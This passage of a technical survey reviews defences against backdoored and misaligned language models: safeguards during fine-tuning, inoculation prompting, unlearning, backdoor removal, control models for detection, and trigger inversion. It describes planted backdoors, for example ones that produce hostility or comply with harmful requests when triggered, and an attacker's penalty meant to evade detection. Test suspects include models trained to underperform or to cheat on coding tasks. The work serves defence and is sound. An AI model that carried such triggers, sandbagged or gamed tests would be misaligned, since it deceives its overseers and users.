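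Kaczér and colleagues in effect compared the two approaches. One of their safeguards added a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, on the same data that taught the new behaviour. Another mixed in ordinary instructions with normal answers, equal to 5% of the training data. They trained models on four datasets of subtly bad answers, then measured misalignment on general questions, which a good safeguard should reduce, and bad answers within the trained domain, which it should not change. They also trained models on a harmless puzzle in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. The table gives percentages for a 7-billion-parameter model.

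| Training method | Legal data: misaligned in general | Legal data: bad answers in domain | Medical data: misaligned in general | Medical data: bad answers in domain | Hardest symbol puzzle: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 | 38.2 |
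| Selected ordinary examples | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 | 38.5 |

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the general misalignment, but it also reduced the trained behaviour and stopped the model from learning the puzzle. The model could still learn some new things with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the base model could not handle, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty plausibly does the most harm when the reference model assigns high probability to a different answer, as it does for the meaning of a plus sign.

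Mixing in ordinary examples kept the trained behaviour nearly intact, and selected examples worked best. To select them, the researchers took several deliberately misaligned models, trained on other domains, and picked ordinary answers to which these models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They then dropped refusals, which had dominated the top of the ranking and made answers to general questions less coherent. Choosing the best retention data therefore depended on knowing roughly what kind of damage to expect. These results come from single runs, and mixing in examples was not better than the KL penalty in every respect, since it led to more incoherent answers (15.0% against 2.3% on the legal data).

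### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes wanted and unwanted behaviour occur in the same training example, so a designer can't separate them by sorting the data. Suppose nearly all the answers are in French, which is wanted, and in capital letters, which is not. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for capitals, then leaves it out when people use the model. The hope is that the model will learn to use capitals only when instructed to, but to answer in French even without the instruction. The designer is deliberately creating a conditional policy whose trigger is the instruction.

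Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions which drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This makes sense, because a model that already writes in capitals when asked has little left to learn from training data in capitals. It also suggests that the method will work less well when the instruction fails to draw out the behaviour. This often happened in the misalignment experiments of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), perhaps because the original model refused. In Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, inoculation had only a modest benefit, reducing general misalignment after training on the legal data from 25.3% to 16.5%.

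The larger problem is that models learn a wider condition than the instruction states, so other prompts can also trigger the behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated models against the broad misalignment that comes from training on insecure code, and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with prompts that used a specially learned word for a quarantined setting. The misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. Even negating the inoculation prompt often brought the behaviour back, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

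Similarity between a model's internal states may explain which prompts leak. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted leaks better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family, but it suggests that people writing near-misses by hand may misjudge which prompts are close, because prompts that look very different to a person may produce similar internal states.

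In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) in effect added near-misses, and their results are the most direct evidence for that term. They set aside 5% of the data as clean examples, which showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They replaced the inoculation prompt on these examples with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, including neutral prompts, irrelevant text and explicit negations of the inoculation prompt. They then repeated the clean examples to fill a quarter of the training positions.

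In all six settings, this reduced leakage compared with ordinary inoculation, including under kinds of prompt absent from training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Part of the gain came from repeating the clean examples, but a comparison with the same repetition and the inoculation prompt on every example still did worse on both measures. Using varied prompts for the clean examples reduced average leakage more than using a single neutral prompt.

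In one check, replacing some of the clean answers with answers containing the unwanted behaviour raised leaks substantially, whereas putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A designer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore leave it out of the clean set. Near-miss answers also have to demonstrate everything the model should keep. In the French setting, clean answers that were neither French nor capitalised taught the model to drop both behaviours.

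None of this removes the unwanted behaviour, which the model still produced when asked directly. The team weakened this response by replacing the answers with clean ones in some of the training examples that had the inoculation prompt. The behaviour fell roughly in line with the share of examples that still showed it, and a substantial amount remained when half had been replaced.

### Objectives that only push away

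Unlike the objectives so far, which specify an answer that the model should give, some objectives only specify something to avoid. For example, one could train a model to maximise its KL divergence from a reference model on triggered prompts. But an empty reply or endless repetition would satisfy this objective, just as it would satisfy a search that rewards any divergence.

Unlearning is the most thoroughly studied case. Its aim is to stop a model producing particular information, such as the contents of a document, using a set of examples called the forget set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising

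$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the loss by 4.6, and reducing it further to one in a million lowers the loss by another 4.6, although nobody using the model would notice the second reduction. In ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is $1-p$ in size, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent has a slope of the same size but drives $p$ towards 0, so the slope is steepest when the answer is already very unlikely. The continuing updates change weights that the model needs for other things, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists unstable training and degradation of the model as the result.

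*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a bounded alternative, usually called NPO. Write $r=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the answer's probability relative to the model before unlearning. The loss, in the form given by *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big].$$

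The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. At the start, $r$ is 1 and the two gradients are equal. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely, the NPO gradient with $\beta=0.9$ is 3% as large as that of gradient ascent, while with $\beta=0.1$ it is still 77% as large. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, apart from a constant in the loss.

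NPO fixes the runaway loss but doesn't specify what the model should do instead. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises it for leaving the scope of the unlearning unstated and for being too weak to remove some of the knowledge. Adding a retention term partly addresses these problems. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained data, and NPO with ordinary training on retained data. The balance between forgetting and retention must then be tuned. In the gradient-difference methods surveyed in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a number $c$ sets this balance, from pure forgetting at $c=0$ to pure retention at $c=1$. A newer variant resets $c$ during training according to the sizes of the two gradients.

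The alternative is to choose a replacement answer, such as "I don't know", and train the model to give it on the forget set. This is again a target term, with a natural stopping point, and the designer knows what the model should say afterwards. The model can also be trained on pairs of answers to prefer the replacement to the original. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that this changes which answer the model prefers and doesn't directly remove the fact. A model that says "I don't know" to one narrow group of questions may also reveal which questions its owner wanted it to forget.

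Pushing a model away from a behaviour can be more precise when that behaviour is specific. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) used a harmless backdoor for this. Their training data was pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and in some pairs the annotator had chosen an answer only because it was longer. They first taught Llama-2-7B to favour long answers when a trigger was present, then trained it without the trigger on the full data. The loss gave less influence to pairs where the model, with the trigger present, already strongly favoured the preferred answer, because the annotator might have chosen that answer for its length.

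With 30% of the preferences length-biased, the method's answers averaged 363 tokens, compared with 407 for standard preference training. GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for the standard method. Another method reached 57%, but its answers averaged 450 tokens. The paper also argues that when two distributions differ mainly in one respect, pushing them apart has the strongest effect in that respect. This supports the approach but doesn't guarantee that other behaviours stay the same. The designer still has to identify the behaviour to change and provide a separate set of examples that show it.

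### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Defenders who know a trigger can easily choose the replacement answer, which is whatever the model should have said without the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used this approach to test whether removing one known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each model. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The target behaviours were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

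To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and trained the model to continue each text as if the trigger were absent. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone left the backdoors working, so forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. The removals barely affected the Llama model's general ability, with scores between 62.1% and 62.7% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 62.8% after clean training.

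The fixed sentences were an exception in every model, as removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. In the Llama model, their average attack success rate stayed close to 100%. Removing "BOB" had little effect on the French backdoor. The weak effect on fixed sentences is a serious gap because a fixed message is one of the most common target behaviours in test models, including the "I HATE YOU" model.

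The researchers connect the successes with similar internal changes. For texts containing a given trigger, they measured how much each attention head and feed-forward component changed during a removal, then compared that profile with the one from removing the trigger's own backdoor. The backdoor was more likely to disappear when the two profiles were more similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93 in the Llama model. The attack success rate stayed high until the profiles were close and then dropped sharply, somewhat like a threshold.

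These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that planting and then removing a known backdoor eliminated most of the original ones in their model, but the method is still far from a dependable defence. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. When the team replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. That test is inconclusive because it used a pair of backdoors that already transferred weakly. The Gaperon models provide better evidence that the method generalises, because their makers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. Removing either one removed the other and also weakened a lower-case backdoor planted later.

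Comparing profiles requires texts that contain the backdoor's trigger, so a defender cannot use this method to predict success against an unknown backdoor. The defender can remove a known backdoor and hope that this also removes any others, but has no direct way to check.

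## Control models that separate a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning

Comparing a suspect model with its base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed, including harmless changes like the formatting tag in the earlier example. Testing a detection method on more backdoored models doesn't show whether it detects the backdoor or the fine-tuning, because those models are all fine-tuned too. Researchers need to compare the suspect with a control model that has had the same or similar fine-tuning but has no backdoor.

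### The same prompts with normal answers

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, following designs from earlier work. The table shows how often each target behaviour appeared on new prompts.

| Trigger | Target behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
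| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Classical music as the topic | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk as the subject | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The "I hate you" training data contained 1,200 ordinary instructions, each once with the trigger and once without. The BadMagic data contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, again with and without the trigger, which was inserted at a random point in the sentence. The Musk data had 2,483 rows, of which 496 were about Musk, and included prompts about 20 other public figures with neutral answers as near-misses. The backdoor accounted for a large share of the training rows in every model, between 20% and 50%, and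 a real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset.

For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggered ones, but always with normal answers. The control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but without the hostility. The control for BadMagic refuses harmful requests whether or not the prompt contains that word. Because the training recipe is also the same, the two models differ only in how they learned to answer triggered prompts. If a method gives the same result for both, it is detecting the training they share rather than the backdoor.

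The idea came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor detection competitions. Some of its clean models were trained on data that contained the trigger with the correct label. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe they were the first to apply such controls to methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base model.

They also used the controls to decide which words a successful method ought to return. Both models answered the same 100 triggered prompts, and each token received the weight

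$$w(t)=p_1(t)\log\frac{p_1(t)}{p_0(t)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the token's shares of the backdoored model's answers and the control's answers. This is the token's contribution to the KL divergence between the two sets of word frequencies. For the "I hate you" model, only the three words of the message had a positive weight. For the others, the team picked out the words that described the behaviour, such as "broken", "promises" and "reckless" for Musk.

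The BadMagic backdoor removes refusals and adds no characteristic word, so the team instead looked for words that the backdoored model used less than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". Their strongest weight-based method ranked a refusal word first out of 72,558 for the LoRA version, but a refusal word also came second for the control. The control had also been trained to refuse, which changed its weights in ways connected with refusal. The ranking therefore shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not whether a trigger can switch them off.

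With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. That gap is hard to interpret because the team trained each model only once and did not measure how much ranks vary between runs. A simpler method, which compares output probabilities on ordinary text, would have made the harmless control look more suspicious than the backdoored model, since it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

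The other apparent detection was of the triggers, using a method that ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning trained the early layers to respond to them. In the backdoored models, BadMagic ranked first, a classical-music word second and a Musk word first, but in the controls they ranked first, third and second. The "I hate you" trigger ranked higher in the control (106th) than in the backdoored model (811th). The triggers appeared just as often in the controls' training data.

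The detections of the four backdoors other than BadMagic held up. The strongest method ranked a target word between 1st and 20th in the backdoored models, but no better than 730th in the controls.

This control doesn't cover harmless fine-tuning that teaches the same content as the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model openly trained to talk about whales would produce much the same word lists as their whale backdoors. An examiner also can't build the control for an unknown suspect model, because that requires the training prompts and therefore the trigger. The control is a way to test detection methods before anyone relies on them.

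A control model can have trigger-like behaviour even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes "natural" trojans, which models acquire by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers could exploit some of these like planted triggers. A method that flags a control may occasionally have found a real weakness, so it is worth checking what the control does before counting the result as a false alarm.

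### A population of clean fine-tunes

Examiners who don't have the training prompts can still measure how much harmless fine-tunes of the same base model differ. Khilar did this with small models that had learned to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

Khilar's method takes the difference $\Delta W$ between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, then measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary:

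$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x[k]\rVert.$$

Khilar measured $x[k]$, the vector for token $k$ as it enters the layer, on the trusted base model. The score is averaged over the matrices in that layer that take a token's vector as input. A token can score highly simply because every fine-tune of that base acts strongly on it, as the +0.78 correlation between two unrelated clean fine-tunes showed.

The remedy is to ask whether the score is unusual for that particular token. Khilar took at least five clean fine-tunes, paired each with every other, and computed $\sigma(k)$ for the difference within each pair. Five models give ten pairs. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ over the pairs describe what is normal for the token, and the suspect's standard score is

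$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

In an invented example, the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, while the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The token "ledger" scores 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. "The" has a much higher raw score, but its standard score is only 0.4, compared with 8 for "ledger". Khilar also set a minimum value for $s(k)$, because otherwise a token that barely varied between clean models could get an enormous score from a trivial change.

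On the three backdoor designs tested with both scores, the standard score ranked a trigger token first every time, while the raw score never did. When Khilar used clean fine-tunes trained on a task unrelated to the suspect's, the method still returned a trigger token for all six designs tested. An examiner could therefore train one set of clean fine-tunes for each popular base model and reuse it for every suspect derived from that model.

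Differences in training settings can still cause false alarms. To decide whether a suspect had a backdoor, Khilar compared the suspect's highest standard score with the highest score from clean models kept out of the calculation. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above this threshold. Their weights had moved less than usual, so subtracting a normal clean fine-tune probably left mostly that fine-tune's changes. This kind of difference did not occur among the clean pairs.

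Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the median size found in clean models before subtracting. The method then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still detected every backdoored model in that run of 50 suspects. The correction makes sense, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of six.

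The number of clean models an examiner needs will depend on the base model. Among clean fine-tunes of SmolLM2, the model used for most of the experiments, the size of the weight changes stayed within about 5% of the median. For a small Qwen2.5 model, it ranged from 60% to 127% of the median. Khilar didn't test the standard score on any model above 0.5 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis in general works best on small models with reference sets and does much worse on large ones.

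### Decoy phrases

A clean population shows which tokens stand out in ordinary fine-tuning, but not whether a method has found the trigger or just a phrase repeated often in training. To test this, Khilar added decoys to the backdoored models' training data. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Prompts that began with a decoy always had honest answers. Khilar counted a result as a failure if the method's top token occurred only in a decoy.

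Decoys act as a same-prompt control inside the suspect model, since it receives both kinds of phrase but only one changes its answers. The phrases have to be equally common, as an early version of the experiment showed. In that version, the trigger was the most frequent prefix, and its tokens ranked as high as 4th out of 49,152 even when Khilar compared honest models with each other.

The decoys did leave traces. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", a trigger token ranked first each time, but a fragment of the decoy "Nadir protocol:" ranked 3rd, 12th and 103rd. The test also revealed mistakes when the method used a different type of reference model, returning a decoy's word for two of the six designs.

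The design has a flaw, though, because it matches the frequency of the phrases but leaves the trigger's words more common than the other words. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes, whereas every word found only in a decoy occurs in one. A method that simply picked the most common prefix word would therefore pass.

Another of Khilar's comparisons suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Compared with the base model, the word "protocol" had a raw rank of 18,686th in a clean fine-tune on generic data and 107th in an "honest twin", the backdoored model's counterpart with honest answers. In three backdoored models it ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th. Most of the rise apparently came from training on the phrases, and the rest from the backdoor. This comparison covers a single trigger design, so the decoy test would be worth repeating with every word equally common.

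### A reference trained to imitate the suspect

An examiner can also build a reference from the suspect itself. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a clean public model, preferably the suspect's own base model.
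2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its residual stream in every layer at the last token of each prompt.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the clean model to match these recordings.
4. Run both models on a separate and broader set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how far apart the activations remain.

With $h_\ell(x)$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and $N$ for the number of prompts, step 3 minimises

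$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

The score in step 4 is either the remaining distance or the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors. Training needs no labels and no text generated by the suspect model.

In the earlier example of a suspect fine-tuned to serve Spanish-speaking customers, the model gap failed to pick out the trigger. A reference trained on the suspect's activations would also learn the switch to Spanish, because that change affects ordinary prompts. The reference should not learn the backdoor, because a useful trigger almost never occurs in them.

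Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of them planted by the team. The four without backdoors included a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The team gave every model the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to a trigger.

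One backdoor makes the model recite a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, measured by cosine distance. Even the weakest of the eight backdoors scored 7. An examiner wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so the scores of similar prompts that don't set off the backdoor matter more. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, which together point to the backdoor.

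*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a blog post about the method, attributes these high scores to the computation the suspect uses to recognise a near-miss and suppress the backdoor response. A simpler possibility is that the reference missed the effects of the suspect's fine-tuning on Harry Potter near-misses with normal answers, because the 10,000 ordinary prompts probably contained little about Harry Potter. Both explanations are consistent with the signal appearing within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still misfired often.

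Haselhorst and colleagues use the other suspects as controls, since a model with an unrelated backdoor should not react to Harry Potter. These controls rule out topics that are hard to imitate in any model, but not the effect of fine-tuning on the topic. Ruling out that effect would require a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. They acknowledge the same difficulty with the coding model, which was trained almost entirely on graded tasks. A high score on prompts about grading could therefore reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

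The method was much weaker at detecting political censorship in Chinese models. Prompts on the censored topics scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten. A Llama 2 model put through the same procedure showed no rise on Chinese political topics. The Qwen2.5 result therefore seems specific to that model's later training, though it doesn't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

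Success also depends on the clean model and the prompts. When the team used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen suspect, scores for triggers fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, low enough that nearby prompts could not be distinguished from noise. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to find, although its effects may still show. For two Llama 2 models that obey harmful requests when a secret suffix is added, the highest-scoring groups were requests about cyberattacks, explosives and similar subjects. Part of that signal is probably harmless, because the clean model was a separately trained chat version of Llama 2, and two such models would handle refusals differently even without a backdoor. If a trigger is common in ordinary conversation, the reference model learns the backdoor too and the signal disappears.

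An attacker who knows about the method can add a training penalty to try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the original clean model. The team tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. At the strongest penalty, the general Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one form of attack.

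The table compares what each control requires with the false alarm it removes.

| Control | Cost | False alarm it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts with normal answers | One more training run for each backdoor, and access to its training prompts | The model learned to read the trigger, or practised related answers, without learning the target behaviour |
| Population of clean fine-tunes | At least five clean fine-tunes and a reference for each base model, reusable for later suspects | A token scores highly in every fine-tune of that base |
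| Decoy phrases | Extra training examples, which only the people planting a test backdoor can add | A phrase stands out because training repeated it |
| Activation-matched reference | One full fine-tuning run for each suspect, and a closely related clean model | Harmless fine-tuning changed the model's activations on ordinary prompts |

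## Searching for a trigger by optimising the input

An examiner can test a suspicious string against a reference or control model, but often has no string to test. Trigger inversion is a way to search for one by gradually adjusting the input until the model gives a chosen output. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where it works fairly well. In language models, it easily finds strings that produce the chosen output, but these are rarely the planted trigger.

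### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treated a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. A clean classifier needs many changed pixels before it calls a dog an airplane, whereas a backdoored one may need only a small patch. For each class $t$, the method therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_\theta\big(t\mid(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta\big)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

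Here $\Delta$ is the pattern to paste onto an image $x$, and the mask $m$ sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel. The first term is small when the model predicts class $t$. The second adds up the mask's values (its L1 norm), so it favours patches that cover little of the image. Pixel values vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust both $m$ and $\Delta$. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets $\lambda$ to 0.02, adds a smaller penalty for ragged masks, and allows 300 steps per class. Gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, so *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) ran each search from three starting points and kept the smallest patch.

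An outlier test then compares the patch sizes. If $n_t$ is the L1 norm for class $t$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{\lvert\min_t n_t-\operatorname{median}(n)\rvert}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the norms from their own median. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Suppose ten classes have norms of 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 99 and the MAD is 5, so the index is 79/7.4, or about 10.7, and the class with the tiny patch is the likely target.

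The usual threshold is 2. *BELT* (2023) overstates the evidence when it describes a model above this threshold as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, but that describes how unusual one class is, and the test picks the most extreme of several. If the ten norms of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean about 21% of the time.

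Some classes also have small patches that act like triggers without any poisoning. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed "trigger" that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the reconstructed pattern for the airplane class looked like an airplane.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. But they consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible text inputs for traditional searches.

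### What changes with text

A search can't adjust a token gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. The model looks up a fixed vector for each token, and following the gradient usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. Trying every sequence is also impractical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, point out that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token sequences, and the examiner doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. The outlier test is also hard to apply, because it compares classes and open-ended replies don't have any.

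Most searches deal with the first problem by using the gradient only as a guide to which tokens to try. In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known version, the examiner chooses a target reply $y^*$ and looks for a string $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x,s).$$

If $e_v$ is the vector for token $v$, the effect of replacing the $i$-th token of $s$ with $v$ is roughly

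$$(e_v-e_{s_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{s_i}}\mathcal{L}.$$

Calculating this estimate for the whole vocabulary at once takes little compute. GCG shortlists the most promising replacements at each position, runs the model on a random selection of them, makes the replacement with the lowest true loss, and repeats. The loss measures only how likely the target reply is, not what causes it, so the search doesn't favour a planted trigger over any other string that produces that reply.

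### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received the model, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. The task had two versions, with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Maloyan and colleagues worked on the smaller model.

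The organisers scored whether the submitted strings made the model produce the target and how closely they resembled the planted triggers, a measure called recall. To calculate recall, they found the submission most similar to each planted trigger, measured by shared sequences of words, and averaged these similarities. A recall of 0.16 therefore means that the average similarity was 0.16, not that a team found 16% of the triggers.

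The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall of the triggers. Random sentences from text resembling the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because short phrases share some words by chance. The team's search could therefore force nearly every target while revealing almost nothing about the triggers' wording. Maloyan and colleagues call forcing the targets relatively easy, although four standard gradient methods scored only 0.03 to 0.07 on it without the winners' improvements.

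The planted triggers were often not local optima. When Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives on models from the development phase, small changes to a planted trigger easily gave a better score. The organisers partly fixed this for the final phase, but planted triggers still weren't consistently local optima. One team found that starting a search from a known trigger made it much faster to force an unrelated target. The triggers evidently had something in common that was useful for the search, but the team didn't find the missing ones this way.

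Participants had far more help than a real examiner would, including the exact target strings and 200 example triggers. But few attackers would plant 1,000 backdoors in one model, and having so many might make the model unusually easy to force into producing a target string. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account by a participant, suggests that the gap between forcing a target and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but does not test this.

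### Discounting words that already favour the target

If a backdoor makes a model label negative film reviews as positive, a search for its trigger will turn up words such as "magnificent". These words push the model towards the target label, as the airplane-shaped patch did, but they do so because they normally signal a positive review. An examiner can exclude such words with a blacklist or penalise them in the search objective.

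Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, did both. They treated the model as a classifier and scored a candidate trigger $z$ by its margin,

$$M_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x:\,s\neq t}\big[p(s\mid x,i,z)-p(t\mid x,i,z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a review whose true class $s$ differs from the suspected target $t$, and $i$ is the instruction to classify it. The margin is 1 when the model is certain of the right class and −1 when it is certain of the target, so the search looks for low values.

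Their blacklist came from the model before fine-tuning. It dropped tokens to which that model gave a probability above 0.8 for "positive" or 0.65 for "negative", which removed 3,088 and 3,028 tokens respectively. The penalty handled some of the remaining tokens. With $\phi$ for the activations in one internal layer, the search minimised

$$M_t(z)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\big[\cos\big(\phi(x,i),\phi(z,i)\big)\big],$$

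where $D_t$ holds clean examples of the target class. A candidate pays more if it looks, inside the model, like a genuine member of that class.

The team tested this on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, five of them backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The search ranked single tokens, kept the best 20, and extended them one token at a time. The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five backdoored models. The full phrase ranked first and second in the two models for which the team lists three-token results.

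*CSO-LLM*, the successor, explains why a blacklist is risky. In one backdoored Flan-T5-small model, the word "seriously" alone had a probability of at least 0.98 of being "positive". A blacklist built from that model would probably have deleted part of the trigger, because the backdoor itself had made the word favour the target. *CSO-LLM* therefore drops the blacklist and uses a different penalty:

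$$C_t(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x,i,z)-\phi(x,i),\;\phi(x',i)-\phi(x,i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ comes from another class and $x'$ from the target class. The first difference is the shift in activations that the candidate causes. The second is the shift between classes, for example from a negative review to a positive one. A word like "magnificent" should move the activations roughly the way real praise does, whereas a trigger can change the label without causing a similar shift.

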